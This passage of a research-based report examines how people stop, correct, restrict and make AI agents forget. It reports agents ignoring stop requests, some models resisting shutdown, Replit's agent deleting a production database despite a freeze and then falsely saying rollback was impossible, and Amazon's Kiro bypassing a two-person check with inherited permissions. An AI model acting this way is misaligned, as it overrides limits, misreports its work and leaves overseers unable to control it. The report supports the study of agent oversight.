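Munirathinam then tested an enforced stop on six models, using simulated tools. Code in the harness checked every tool result before the model received it, and ended the run as soon as it found the line that marks a halt. Each model had 20 runs with this code, 20 in which the halt was only a request, and 10 with no halt. The enforced stop worked in all 120 runs, while the request worked in 28 of 120.

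The figure of 120 is true by construction. Once the code finds the marker, the harness gives the model no further turn, so the model cannot choose to continue, and any other model would have scored the same. The test did show that the code worked when a model asked for several tools in one reply, and that it did not end any of the 60 runs that had no halt. Because the tools were simulated, the test did not check whether a real command would keep running after the stop, which is how Crewroom's interrupt failed.

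The control effect of each kind of stop follows from these counts. The promised state is that the agent uses no tool after the halt, and *b* is the probability that it would use none even without a halt.

**Enforced stop: 120/120 − *b* = 1 − *b***

**Stop request: 28/120 − *b* ≈ 0.23 − *b***

In the server health check, *b* was 0 because every run without a halt continued to the end. If *b* was also 0 here, the effects are 1 and 0.23. Their difference is about 0.77 for any *b*, because *b* cancels out.

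That average covers a wide spread between models. Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28 successful requests, so enforcement added nothing to its score. The other five models stopped in 8 of 100 runs, and enforcement raised their score by 0.92.

| Model | Released | Stopped on request, health check | Stopped on request, simulated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0 of 20 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0 of 20, then 0 of 20 in the repeat | 5 or fewer of 20 |
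| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | Not tested | 5 or fewer of 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Not tested | 5 or fewer of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Not tested | 5 or fewer of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | Not tested | 5 or fewer of 20 |

With this kind of enforcement, the code reacts to a line of text in a tool result, so anyone who can put that line into a file or web page the agent reads can stop the agent. A button does not have this weakness. An unwanted stop usually does less harm than a missed one, but it would be a nuisance on a long job.

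The harness also has to end the exchange itself, because a model may not stop when text is inserted to end it. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that write out their reasoning before they answer, by inserting the marker that normally closes the reasoning. When the marker was inserted early, the models often continued to reason in the answer section, and their answers could be up to ten times as long. The paper also tested a plain request to answer faster. Models generally wrote less, but on harder problems some abandoned their reasoning and gave wrong answers. The study is only indirect evidence about agents, because it tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on mathematics and programming problems without tools.

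### Changing the task instead of ending it

People also interrupt agents to correct them. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a test built from 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. The user's first request was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive. A second message, sent about 60 per cent of the way through, added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition, but never asked the agent to stop altogether. The researchers scored each run against the final version of the request.

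The best of the six models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 91 of 165 tasks when the message added a requirement. In matched runs that never received the message, it succeeded in 22. The message therefore had a control effect of (91 − 22)/165, or about 0.42. When the message corrected the original request, most models almost never succeeded without it, as expected if that request was wrong. The message mattered less when the user withdrew a condition, because agents often reached the right result without it.

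These scores reflect skill with websites as well as obedience. An agent could accept the new requirement and still fail because it couldn't navigate the site, whereas stopping requires no such skill. The delay is still relevant to stopping. Success rose over roughly the first ten actions after the message and then levelled off, which is acceptable for a change of plan but much too slow for a stop.

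InterruptBench tested six models, all from 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 (released between September and November), a Qwen3 model, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral Large 3. None of these experiments covers a model released in the second half of 2026. The closest evidence is a product change in September, when OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) made it possible to correct OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it finishes responding. The correction reaches the model sooner, but the model still has to act on it.

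Newer models may well respond better, and Gemini's results show that a model can stop reliably when asked. But being newer does not seem to be enough, since Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model in the enforcement test, stopped in at most a quarter of its runs. Other researchers have found that some models resist being shut down while a task is unfinished.

### Why keep the request

A stop request, unlike an enforced stop, lets the agent clean up and report before stopping. Under Munirathinam's proposed standard, an agent may take the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state and is then asked for a short account of what it did. An agent moving files between two folders could finish the current file and report which ones remain. A harness that ends the run at once can list the commands it ran, but it may be unable to identify which part of the plan was half done.

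Requests can also come from people who have no access to the harness. For example, the owner of a database may see a stranger's agent working through it with a valid password. The owner can cut the connection, but the agent may treat that as a fault and try again. With a halt notice, the owner can at least give the agent the reason. Under the standard, each notice carries an identifier and can include a reason and a contact, so a log can later show who asked the agent to stop and when, whether or not it complied. A harness can keep the same record when someone presses a stop button, so record-keeping is a reason to prefer requests mainly when the person asking does not control the harness.

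If one company controls both, it can send the request at the start of the short grace period before an enforced stop. A model that ignores the request will keep working on the task until the stop. In the simulated test, agents that received only a request took an average of 1.6 more actions after it.

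## Deleting what an assistant remembers

A model can agree to forget something, just as it can agree to stop, without anything in the system changing. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) told ChatGPT a fact and then asked it to forget it, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. With Microsoft's Copilot, she also removed the fact from the list of saved memories. Copilot said it would not retain the information but referred to it again later, because the original chat was still in its history.

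A delete button is more dependable than a typed request because it acts on stored data, whatever the model replies. But a button usually deletes from only one kind of storage, and a single sentence from a user can be saved in several.

### Where a door code goes

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) follows one piece of information through an agent's memory. Alice tells her assistant that her new door code is 74200. That evening the model writes a summary of the day and a separate fact, "Alice's door code is 74200". A week later it writes a profile entry based on the summary. The summary, the fact and the profile entry are derived memories, meaning that the system wrote them from something the user said.

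Less visible copies can remain too. The system computes an embedding of each item, a list of numbers that lets it search by meaning. An attacker can often reconstruct much of the text from those numbers. Databases keep deleted rows in unused space until something overwrites them. Backups made before the deletion still contain the item, and logs may hold the conversation. If the company trains models on chats, the code may also influence a model's weights.

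| Copy of 74200 | Alice deletes the message | Alice deletes the saved fact | The system deletes the message and everything derived from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message in the chat history | Gone | Stays | Gone |
| Saved fact | Stays | Gone | Gone |
| Summary of the day | Stays | Stays | Gone |
| Profile entry | Stays | Stays | Gone |
| Embeddings | Only the message's own goes | Only the fact's own goes | Gone from search |
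| Logs and backups | Stay until they expire | Stay until they expire | Stay until they expire |
| Model weights, after training on the chat | Stay as they are | Stay as they are | Stay as they are |

The kind of deletion in the last column requires lineage, a record of which stored items the system used to write each derived memory. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini did not offer it when Ohrimenko examined them. Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, while ChatGPT only lets them delete whole conversations. But when a Gemini user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, later replies still contained enough to work out that the user lived there.

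Searching for related messages is a poor substitute for lineage. Ohrimenko tested it on 20 invented people by deleting every message close enough in meaning to the deletion request. With a loose definition of "close", the assistant could still answer 9 per cent of questions about the deleted facts, and its accuracy on facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100 to 86 per cent. An even looser definition made the search delete as thoroughly as lineage, but cut that accuracy to about 26 per cent.

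### One question after the deletion

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model reveals a secret after the system has deleted the message containing it. The researchers invented 200 users and built two versions of an agent's memory for each. In one version, the user revealed a secret code, and the system combined the stored messages into a summary, then deleted the message with the code. The other version was the same except that a neutral message replaced the one with the code.

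The researchers then asked the model once, directly, for the secret. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, gave the exact code for 68 per cent of the users who had revealed one and for none of the matched controls. With a second set of 200 users, built from unfamiliar templates, the figures were 64 per cent and zero.

The control runs rule out lucky guesses, but they don't measure the deletion's effect, because the benchmark has no runs in which the user revealed the secret and kept the message. If the model answers correctly 68 per cent of the time with the message still in place, as it does after the deletion, then the deletion had no effect by this measure.

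The researchers also made sure that the secret survived. Their summary was the messages joined word for word, and the deletion left it intact. When the memory held only messages, without a summary, the model recovered no secrets. The 68 per cent therefore measures how readily a model repeats a secret that is still in a summary, not how often the summaries in real products contain one.

A second experiment removed the complete code from memory but left its parts. Each secret consisted of a region, a word and a number, stored as three separate entries, and the rule for joining them was public. None of the 1,248 memory states shown to the three small models contained the whole code, but the models still reconstructed it exactly in 62 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the set of users. A developer who searches the memory for the whole code and finds nothing therefore cannot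 conclude that the models cannot recover it. When the researchers left out the number, no model produced the full code, but all three often gave the other two parts.

When the researchers deleted everything derived from the secret message, recovery of the message fell to zero in every case they tested. This was close to a best case because the benchmark had a complete record of what was derived from what, which real products may lack.

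Checking a deletion by asking about it can also go wrong. In one set of tests, the models were told to answer in a format that the scoring program did not read. Two of the three models, Mistral and Phi-3, scored zero, although 77 and 78 of their 104 replies, respectively, contained the secret. A user who types "What was my door code?" to make sure it has gone may also cause the system to store it again. When the system could save the answer it had just given, Qwen's recall in a new session rose from 64 of 76 cases to all 76. The other two models showed no consistent rise.

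### What an attacker finds in the files

Ameur and colleagues had real models write the memory, so their experiment is a better guide to how often secrets spread. They replayed ten very long conversations from a public benchmark, planted 71 secrets such as door codes, and had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write summaries and facts after each session. The model copied the exact secret into a derived memory in 60 of 71 cases. A smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model did so in 14 of 35. Neither model is close to those in current products, which may copy secrets more or less often.

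The researchers then deleted the 71 messages and assumed that an attacker had every file and all the current encryption keys, as someone might after stealing a laptop or seizing a server.

| Method of deletion | Secrets the attacker recovered, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion of the message | 70 |
| A separate key for each item, with the message's key destroyed | 67 |
| Keys that follow the lineage | 0 |

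A secret counts as "recovered" here even if the attacker finds only a readable memory that mentions its topic, such as a door code, without the number. But with separate keys, the attacker could read 60 of the secrets exactly. Destroying the message's key made the leftovers on the disk unreadable, but each summary had its own key, which still worked.

The paper also tests mem0, an open-source program that gives agents a memory. Version 2.2.1 wrote 11 memories from six messages containing three secrets. The researchers searched for the secret topics and deleted all three memories that matched. All three secrets were still in the files, but no remaining memory mentioned them, so a user looking at the list would have concluded that the deletion had worked. One reason the secrets remained is that mem0 copies the text of each deleted memory into a history table. In a run with 60 messages, the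 researchers deleted 20 memories and then found six secrets in that table.

### Keys that follow the lineage

Linera, the scheme from which the attacker recovered nothing, does not need to find the copies of a deleted message, because deleting the message makes it impossible to compute the keys of everything derived from it.

1. The system holds one small secret, the root of a tree. Each stored item gets a random tag, and the system computes a value for the item by walking down the tree along the path that the tag spells out.
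2. For an original message, this value is the key. The system encrypts Alice's message with it.
3. When the model writes the summary, the system takes the keys of everything the model had in front of it, adds the summary's own value, and scrambles them together into a new key. It makes the profile entry's key in the same way, from the summary's key and any others involved.
4. To read the profile entry later, the system recomputes the keys in order, beginning with the messages.
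5. When Alice deletes her message, the system removes the path to that message from the tree and keeps the branches on either side. It can still compute the value of every other item.

If H is the scrambling function, k a key and v an item's own value, the chain is:

**k(summary) = H(k(Alice's message), k(other messages), v(summary))**

**k(profile) = H(k(summary), v(profile))**

Nobody can compute k(summary) without k(Alice's message), or k(profile) without k(summary). This also applies to encrypted copies in backups that the company cannot edit. Each deletion adds at most 32 pieces of 40 bytes each to the secret the system must keep.

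The guarantee depends on recording everything in the model's input when it wrote each memory. When the researchers recorded only the three items closest in meaning, the attacker could still find the topic of 13 of the 71 secrets. The security proof also assumes that the attacker never saw the root of the tree as it was before the deletion, so the company would undo the protection if its nightly backup included that root. The scheme cannot erase copies that left the system earlier, or a door code that Alice repeated in a message she did not delete.

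### How much else goes with it

Deleting by lineage also removes memories unrelated to the secret. If Alice's message was in the model's context when it summarised her day, deleting the message also deletes the whole summary, including the part about her dentist. In the run with the smaller model, deleting one message erased an average of 58 of the 967 derived memories.

Ameur and colleagues give a formula for the loss. Suppose the system made a memory from *f* turns of conversation, and the user deletes a random share *p* of all turns. Each turn survives with probability 1 − *p*. The memory survives only if all *f* of its turns do, so the probabilities multiply:

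**P(memory survives) = (1 − p)^f**

If a user deletes 1 per cent of turns, a memory made from four turns survives with probability 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, while one made from 130 turns survives with probability 0.99¹³⁰, or about 0.27.

It is ordinary for a memory to depend on about 130 turns. In the experiment, the model wrote each session's summary with three earlier memories in view, and those drew on still earlier ones, so the number of turns behind each summary grew. For the larger model the average was 181.5 turns, and deleting 1 per cent of turns erased 73.0 per cent of the derived memories. Applying the formula to the average gives a loss of 84 per cent. This is too high because memories made from few turns survive much more often than those made from the average number. Applying the formula to each memory separately gives 77.2 per cent. When the model instead wrote facts from four turns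 at a time, without seeing earlier memories, the measured and predicted losses were both 3.8 per cent.

Real users do not delete at random. When someone deletes everything said on one embarrassing evening, the deletions all affect the same few summaries, so the loss should be smaller than the formula predicts.

The loss can also be repaired. With long summaries, deleting 1 per cent of turns cut the agent's score on questions about the surviving conversation from 27.8 to 13.8. Having the model rewrite the missing summaries from the surviving messages took 19 minutes on one graphics processor and brought the score back to 27.9. With four-turn facts, the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. Developers who want thorough deletion that does little damage have good reason to let the model write from short stretches of conversation. mem0 shows its model the last ten messages by default, and with lineage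 keys only 3 of 130 memories survived the longer test.

Ohrimenko suggests showing users what a deletion would remove and asking them to confirm it. A user who sees that deleting a door code would also delete three weeks of summaries might prefer to change the lock instead.

### Not repeating a fact and never having stored it

An assistant that stops mentioning a fact may still have it. Ohrimenko gave OpenAI's gpt-5-nano its whole conversation history and asked it to remove facts about invented people. The model answered every question about those facts correctly before the request and 98.5 per cent of them afterwards. For invented authors, accuracy rose from 89 to 95 per cent, perhaps because the request repeated the fact and placed it closer to the question. When Ohrimenko's own system deleted by lineage, accuracy on the invented people fell from 100 to 2.5 per cent, close to the 1.7 per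 cent the model scored without any memory.

*Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) compares three ways of dealing with an unwanted exchange in a long conversation. The experiment used Google's Gemma 3, an open-weight model that computes numbers from a conversation and uses them when it replies. Ramesh recorded which exchange each number came from, so that the system could exclude the numbers from an unwanted exchange on request.

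| What happened to the exchange | Histories in which the model gave the deleted answer, of 96 |
|---|---|
| Ramesh told the model to forget it | 54 |
| The system excluded its numbers from memory | 15 |
| The model never processed it | 13 |

The 13 in the last row are probably answers that the model could guess or find elsewhere in the conversation. In one history, a user gave a mortgage approval of $350,000 and later corrected it to $400,000. The test was to delete that correction. When told to forget it, the model still answered $400,000. After the memory edit, it answered $350,000, just as it did when it had never processed the correction.

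Ramesh also asked each of 18 questions 200 times, which gives a deleted answer many more chances to appear. Suppose the promise is that none of the 200 replies to a question contains the deleted phrase. The promise held for none of the 18 questions, either with the record left in place or after the instruction to forget, so the instruction had a control effect of 0. After the memory edit, it held for 15 of 18, an effect of about 0.83. It held for the same number when the model had never stored the record, so no method could have been expected to do better.

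An attacker who could read the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers could still do somewhat better than chance at distinguishing an edited memory from one that never held the record. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty, the attack scored between 0.53 and 0.73 on each of 16 records. The edit was probably detectable because the model had processed later parts of the conversation while the deleted exchange was still there. In a smaller test, the edit made the deleted answer less likely than if the model had never encountered it, which could also reveal the deletion. This matters little for a door code, since the attacker learns only that something was there, but it could matter to a person who needs to hide that a subject ever came up.

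### What ChatGPT's controls delete

*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forgetting, which makes a memory less likely to surface, from deleting, which changes what the system stores, keeps active or can recover. ChatGPT has controls of both kinds. Two OpenAI help pages, *Memory in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, describe what these controls did in autumn 2026.

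| Control | What it removes or changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a chat | The chat leaves the user's view at once and OpenAI's systems within 30 days, with exceptions | Saved memories and files that came from it |
| Delete a saved memory | ChatGPT no longer uses it to personalise replies | The chat it came from, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The information itself |
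| "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information in the memory summary | Past chats |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | Information derived from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and any saved memories |
| Use a temporary chat | The chat creates no memories | Possibly a copy for up to 30 days |

OpenAI keeps some deleted chats: those it has already separated from the user's account and stripped of identifying details, and those it has to keep for security or legal reasons. Archived chats stay in the account until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*.

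To remove a door code that ChatGPT has saved, Alice would have to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which she first mentioned the code, then check the memory summary, her other chats, her files and any connected apps. Even if the code is missing from the summary, ChatGPT may still have access to it, because the summary does not list everything ChatGPT may draw on. If she only switches memory off, her chats remain, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if she switches it on again. ChatGPT may also use remembered details, such as a location, in its web searches, so information from a leftover memory can be sent outside the chat.

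OpenAI discloses these limits, and a user who reads both pages can work out what each control does. The controls are still partial, because few people who press Delete will know that the same fact may be stored in a second list.

Anthropic's Claude keeps a summary that users can read in their settings and change by chatting with Claude, according to Willison (2025), who had not yet tried the feature. The model has to carry out a change requested in chat, as it does a stop request, but here the user can open the summary and check the result. Claude also keeps a separate memory for each project, which limits where a saved door code can turn up. The 30-day periods in the table are OpenAI's and may not apply to Claude or Gemini.

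None of these controls removes a chat from a model that has already been trained on it. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on, but by default it does not train on content from business accounts. Removing something a model has learned is called machine unlearning, and the dependable way to do it is to retrain all or part of the model without the data, which is expensive. Cheaper methods adjust the weights directly, but Ohrimenko notes that attackers may still be able to extract the data afterwards.

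### A first name with memory switched off

On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT's memory began to draw on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Nine days later, NDTV's *ChatGPT's "Creepy" Behaviour Irks Users* (2025) reported that ChatGPT was using some people's names although they had never shared them. Some users on X said it did so even with memory and personalisation switched off, according to dev.ua's summary of a TechCrunch report.

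Wang and colleagues include the case in their collection of agent incidents and say the names were inferred from earlier interactions. The evidence for that is thin, since it consists of users' posts and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's questions. The names may have come from users' accounts instead. OpenAI now states that ChatGPT may use the account name when "Reference chat history" is on, so the product can access a name that no chat contains. If it also used that name with the setting off in 2025, either the setting failed or it did not cover account details. A user could have tested whether ChatGPT was using the account name by changing it to something unusual and opening a new chat.

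### Chats that a court ordered OpenAI to keep

For part of 2025, deleting a chat in ChatGPT did not delete it from OpenAI's systems. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted it to preserve evidence. On 13 May, Ona T. Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to start keeping "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

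According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (5 June 2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or developers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI said it held the data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

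OpenAI tried to have the order withdrawn. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that Judge Sidney Stein refused on 26 June. He found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

In October, the two sides agreed to end the duty in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI no longer had to keep chats that users deleted from 26 September onwards. *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (MLex, 2025) reported that the company still held data from before that date, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and still preserved output from certain accounts.

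OpenAI says the data it still held in October 2025 dated from April to September, although the order came in mid-May. The 30-day delay probably explains the earlier data, because a chat deleted in late April could still have been in the systems when the order arrived. A user who deleted a chat in June saw it vanish from the screen as usual, but it remained in storage.

### Reasons for keeping copies

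Companies have legitimate reasons to delete slowly. If deletion were immediate, a person who used a chatbot to plan a crime could destroy the record with one click. OpenAI says it keeps copies of temporary chats for safety. It keeps logs of deleted memories for debugging as well. Courts can require a company to preserve evidence. Some memory systems, such as the Kumiho system that Nguyen and colleagues describe, retain old versions so that an auditor can see what the agent's memory contained at the time.

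Another common reason for delaying deletion is to allow recovery, and a backup that its agent could not delete would have helped PocketOS. But recovery doesn't justify much of the delay in ChatGPT from the user's point of view, because OpenAI does not restore deleted chats, even through its support staff. A user who deletes a chat by mistake gets no benefit from the copy that remains for up to 30 days.

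These reasons support keeping some copies for a limited time, but companies can do that without suggesting on screen that the copies are gone. For a chat deleted on 5 December, ChatGPT could display "Hidden now, deletion due by 4 January", with a note that legal or security duties can delay deletion. OpenAI would have had to leave out the date in the summer of 2025.

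## Permissions, prohibitions and revoked access

Permissions are meant to keep an agent from taking an action at all, whereas stopping the agent or deleting its memory happens after it has done something. Suppose a user wants an agent to tidy a laptop without deleting any family photos. The user can type "never delete my photos" into the chat, add a rule in the agent's settings, run the agent under an account that cannot change the photo folder, or turn on an automatic reviewer that checks each action. These all look like the same prohibition to the user, but each relies on a different part of the system to protect the photos.

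### Four kinds of "never"

| Kind of limit | What enforces it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition typed into the prompt | The model, if it complies | Anything the model has not read, has lost from its context, or has misunderstood |
| Deny rule | The harness, before it runs a tool call | What a permitted program does once it is running |
| Operating-system limit or credential | The operating system, or the outside service that accepts the credential | Why the agent is acting, and whether the user wanted the action |
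| Second model as reviewer | The harness, following the second model's verdict | Whatever the harness does not show the reviewer |

A typed prohibition has the same weakness as a typed request to stop. Summer Yue's instruction to wait disappeared when OpenClaw summarised her conversation, and nothing else in the system prevented the agent from acting. The model also has to recognise that an action would break the prohibition. If it mistakes a live database for a test copy, it can delete the live one while trying to obey.

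With a deny rule, the harness compares each tool call with the rule and refuses any match, regardless of why the model made the call. But the harness checks only the request, so a rule against a particular delete command will not match a script that deletes files as part of its work. Joshi explains that commands are hard to read because approving one safely requires an exact reading, while refusing requires a broad reading that catches anything possibly dangerous. Joshi recommends a separate reader for each purpose, though this leads to more approval requests for unusual but harmless commands. Crewroom failed this item of Joshi's checklist.

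An operating system can confine a command to a sandbox, a set of restrictions on which files and connections the command may use. The restrictions also apply to any script the command starts. In Joshi's tests, they added tens of milliseconds per command. A sandbox works with file paths and types of operation, so it cannot distinguish a deletion the user asked for from a mistaken one in the same folder. It also covers only what runs inside it, so any file-reading tools built into the harness need a separate check.

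A credential is a password, key or token that an outside service accepts as proof of permission. The service checks the credential itself, so neither the model nor the harness can overrule the result. But a credential allows every action its issuer attached to it. According to Wang and colleagues, the token in the PocketOS deletion was meant for managing internet domains but also allowed the deletion of production data.

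A second model can judge consequences that a fixed rule would miss, but its judgements vary. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a program that sits between an agent and its tools. The program uses Claude Sonnet 5 to read each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and to label the tool by its consequences, such as spending, sending or deleting. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the program failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4 per cent of those it should have allowed. Passing uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 per cent.

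Yan also had the program label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of them received different action labels on different runs. The test set deliberately included hard cases, so the error rate on everyday tools may be lower. The program labelled tools in general, without seeing what the agent was asking a tool to do on a given occasion, so it had less information than a reviewer that reads each action. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

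### The freeze at Replit

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a company that sells tools for building software, deleted a production database during a 12-day experiment by Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and given the agent a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent afterwards described the deletion as a "catastrophic failure of judgment".

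The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. That was wrong, and he recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025). If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

The freeze seems to have consisted only of instructions to the agent, because the agent could still access the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion should "never be possible". NDTV quotes his post announcing that Replit had started automatically separating development databases from production ones. Fortune reports that the company also improved its rollback system and introduced a mode in which the agent can only plan.

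Separating the development and production databases limits what an agent can reach, instead of relying on a typed prohibition. An agent with access only to the development database cannot delete the production one, whatever it has read or misunderstood. But somebody still has to move finished changes into production, and an agent that does this needs access to production again.

### Which rule the harness reads first

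A correctly written deny rule can still have no effect, because the harness may approve an action before checking the rule. Suppose a user forbids deletions in the photo folder but also puts the agent in a mode that runs all file changes without asking. If the agent then tries to delete a photo, a harness that checks the mode first runs the deletion. A harness that checks the deny rules first refuses it, although the settings screen looks the same in both cases.

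Under Joshi's card on permissions, the harness should apply refusals before it consults anything that could grant permission, including the mode, an automatic checker, an approval request or a hook program. No later step may override a refusal. Files that come with a project must not widen the agent's permissions until the user has chosen to trust the folder, because a colleague or a stranger may have written those files.

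Crewroom passed tests of the last two requirements but did not meet the first in Joshi's runs. The paper reports that result without further detail. The case is useful mainly as a warning, because Joshi wrote the requirement and had reason to build the harness to meet it.

Another solution is to collect every rule that applies and take the strictest. If "allow" counts as 0, "ask" as 1 and "never" as 2, the two approaches are:

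**First match: decision = value of the first rule that applies**

**Strictest wins: decision = max(values of all the rules that apply)**

If the harness applies the strictest rule that matches, a "never" holds wherever it is in the list. Yan's program works this way and asks the user when no rule applies. But users cannot make exceptions to a prohibition. Someone who forbids all deletions cannot add a rule that permits them in a folder of temporary files, and has to write a narrower prohibition instead. Applying the first rule that matches makes exceptions easy, but an old "always allow" can then override a newer "never".

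Joshi proposes testing the order by trying every combination of rule, mode, hook answer and checker warning, and confirming that the strongest refusal wins each time. Three kinds of rule, five modes, three hook answers and a warning that is either on or off would give 90 combinations. A program can run all of them in moments, but a user trying out settings will see only a few.

### An engineer's access at Amazon

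In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down while an engineer was using Kiro, the company's coding agent. According to Gizmodo's summary of a February 2026 Financial Times report, employees said that Kiro was working autonomously and decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which it had found a problem. The outage lasted 13 hours and affected part of mainland China. Two people normally had to approve Kiro's changes, but the engineer had broader permissions than usual. Wang and colleagues write that the agent inherited those permissions, which let it bypass the check.

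Amazon disputed this account in a post that GeekWire cites as *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It blamed user error (a "misconfigured role") and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. Employees had told the Financial Times that this was at least the second recent disruption involving the company's AI tools. One called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

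Amazon and the employees agree that the role allowed too much. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment without any AI. The agent still matters, because the company had given the access to a person and, by the employees' account, the agent chose how to use it. The systems that checked the role could not tell whether a person or the agent had made that choice.

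An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. That default could not have replaced the two-person check, because the engineer who starts the task can approve the request alone. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which restores the two-person check whether an engineer or an agent is using the role.

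### What people think a permission covers

Software attaches permissions to accounts, folders and tools, while people tend to attach them to the task they have in mind. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 67.3 per cent were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, and 81.3 per cent were more likely to grant one with a clearly limited scope. Nearly all were more comfortable with read-only access. 61.7 per cent said they would never let an agent have sensitive data, and 56.1 per cent said they would never give it administrator control of the computer.

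One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too, which its workspace-wide permission allowed. A deny rule for the other projects would have prevented this, but the interviewee would have had to foresee the problem to write one.

Refusals are also ambiguous. Another interviewee was debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and denied several of its requests. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that it may have been, since users often want the agent to find a permitted alternative. But "no" can mean "do not open my password file" or "do not do anything that needs my password", and a Deny button usually conveys only the narrower meaning.

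The harness can word its refusals to reduce this ambiguity. Joshi recommends that every refusal identify who or what refused, state that the action did not happen and, for firm rules, forbid workarounds. A bare "denied" encourages the model to try again. Even the fuller message is only text and cannot stop the model from trying a workaround, and Joshi leaves open whether models repeat a refused action in a different form.

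Of those surveyed, 73.0 per cent believed they fully understood how their agents behaved, yet 62.6 per cent doubted some of the actions agents reported taking, and 56.1 per cent wanted finer controls over what agents can do and access. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the researchers found many of them through professional contacts and online communities, so these figures may not hold for practitioners in general.

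### Rules that mostly say "ask"

Finer controls help only if people use them to make decisions in advance. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding travel insurance for $12, reading private messages or announcing the user's trip in public.

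The participants worked under one of three systems. One group approved or refused every action. Another had a model that let some actions run and passed the rest to them for approval. The third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
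|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted difference from model review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time either.

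Most required actions went through under all three systems. People who reviewed every action themselves allowed 94.1 per cent of the required ones, and model review allowed 96.9 per cent. Where users set their own rules, those set to "never" blocked 11 of 385 required actions.

The simulated assistant attempted every action in the script, so all the overreach would have succeeded without any control. The control effect therefore equals the share of overreach blocked, which was about 0.60, 0.54 and 0.40 for the three systems. The effect varied much more by kind of rule than by system.

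| Rule covering the action | Overreach actions | Blocked | Control effect |
|---|---|---|---|
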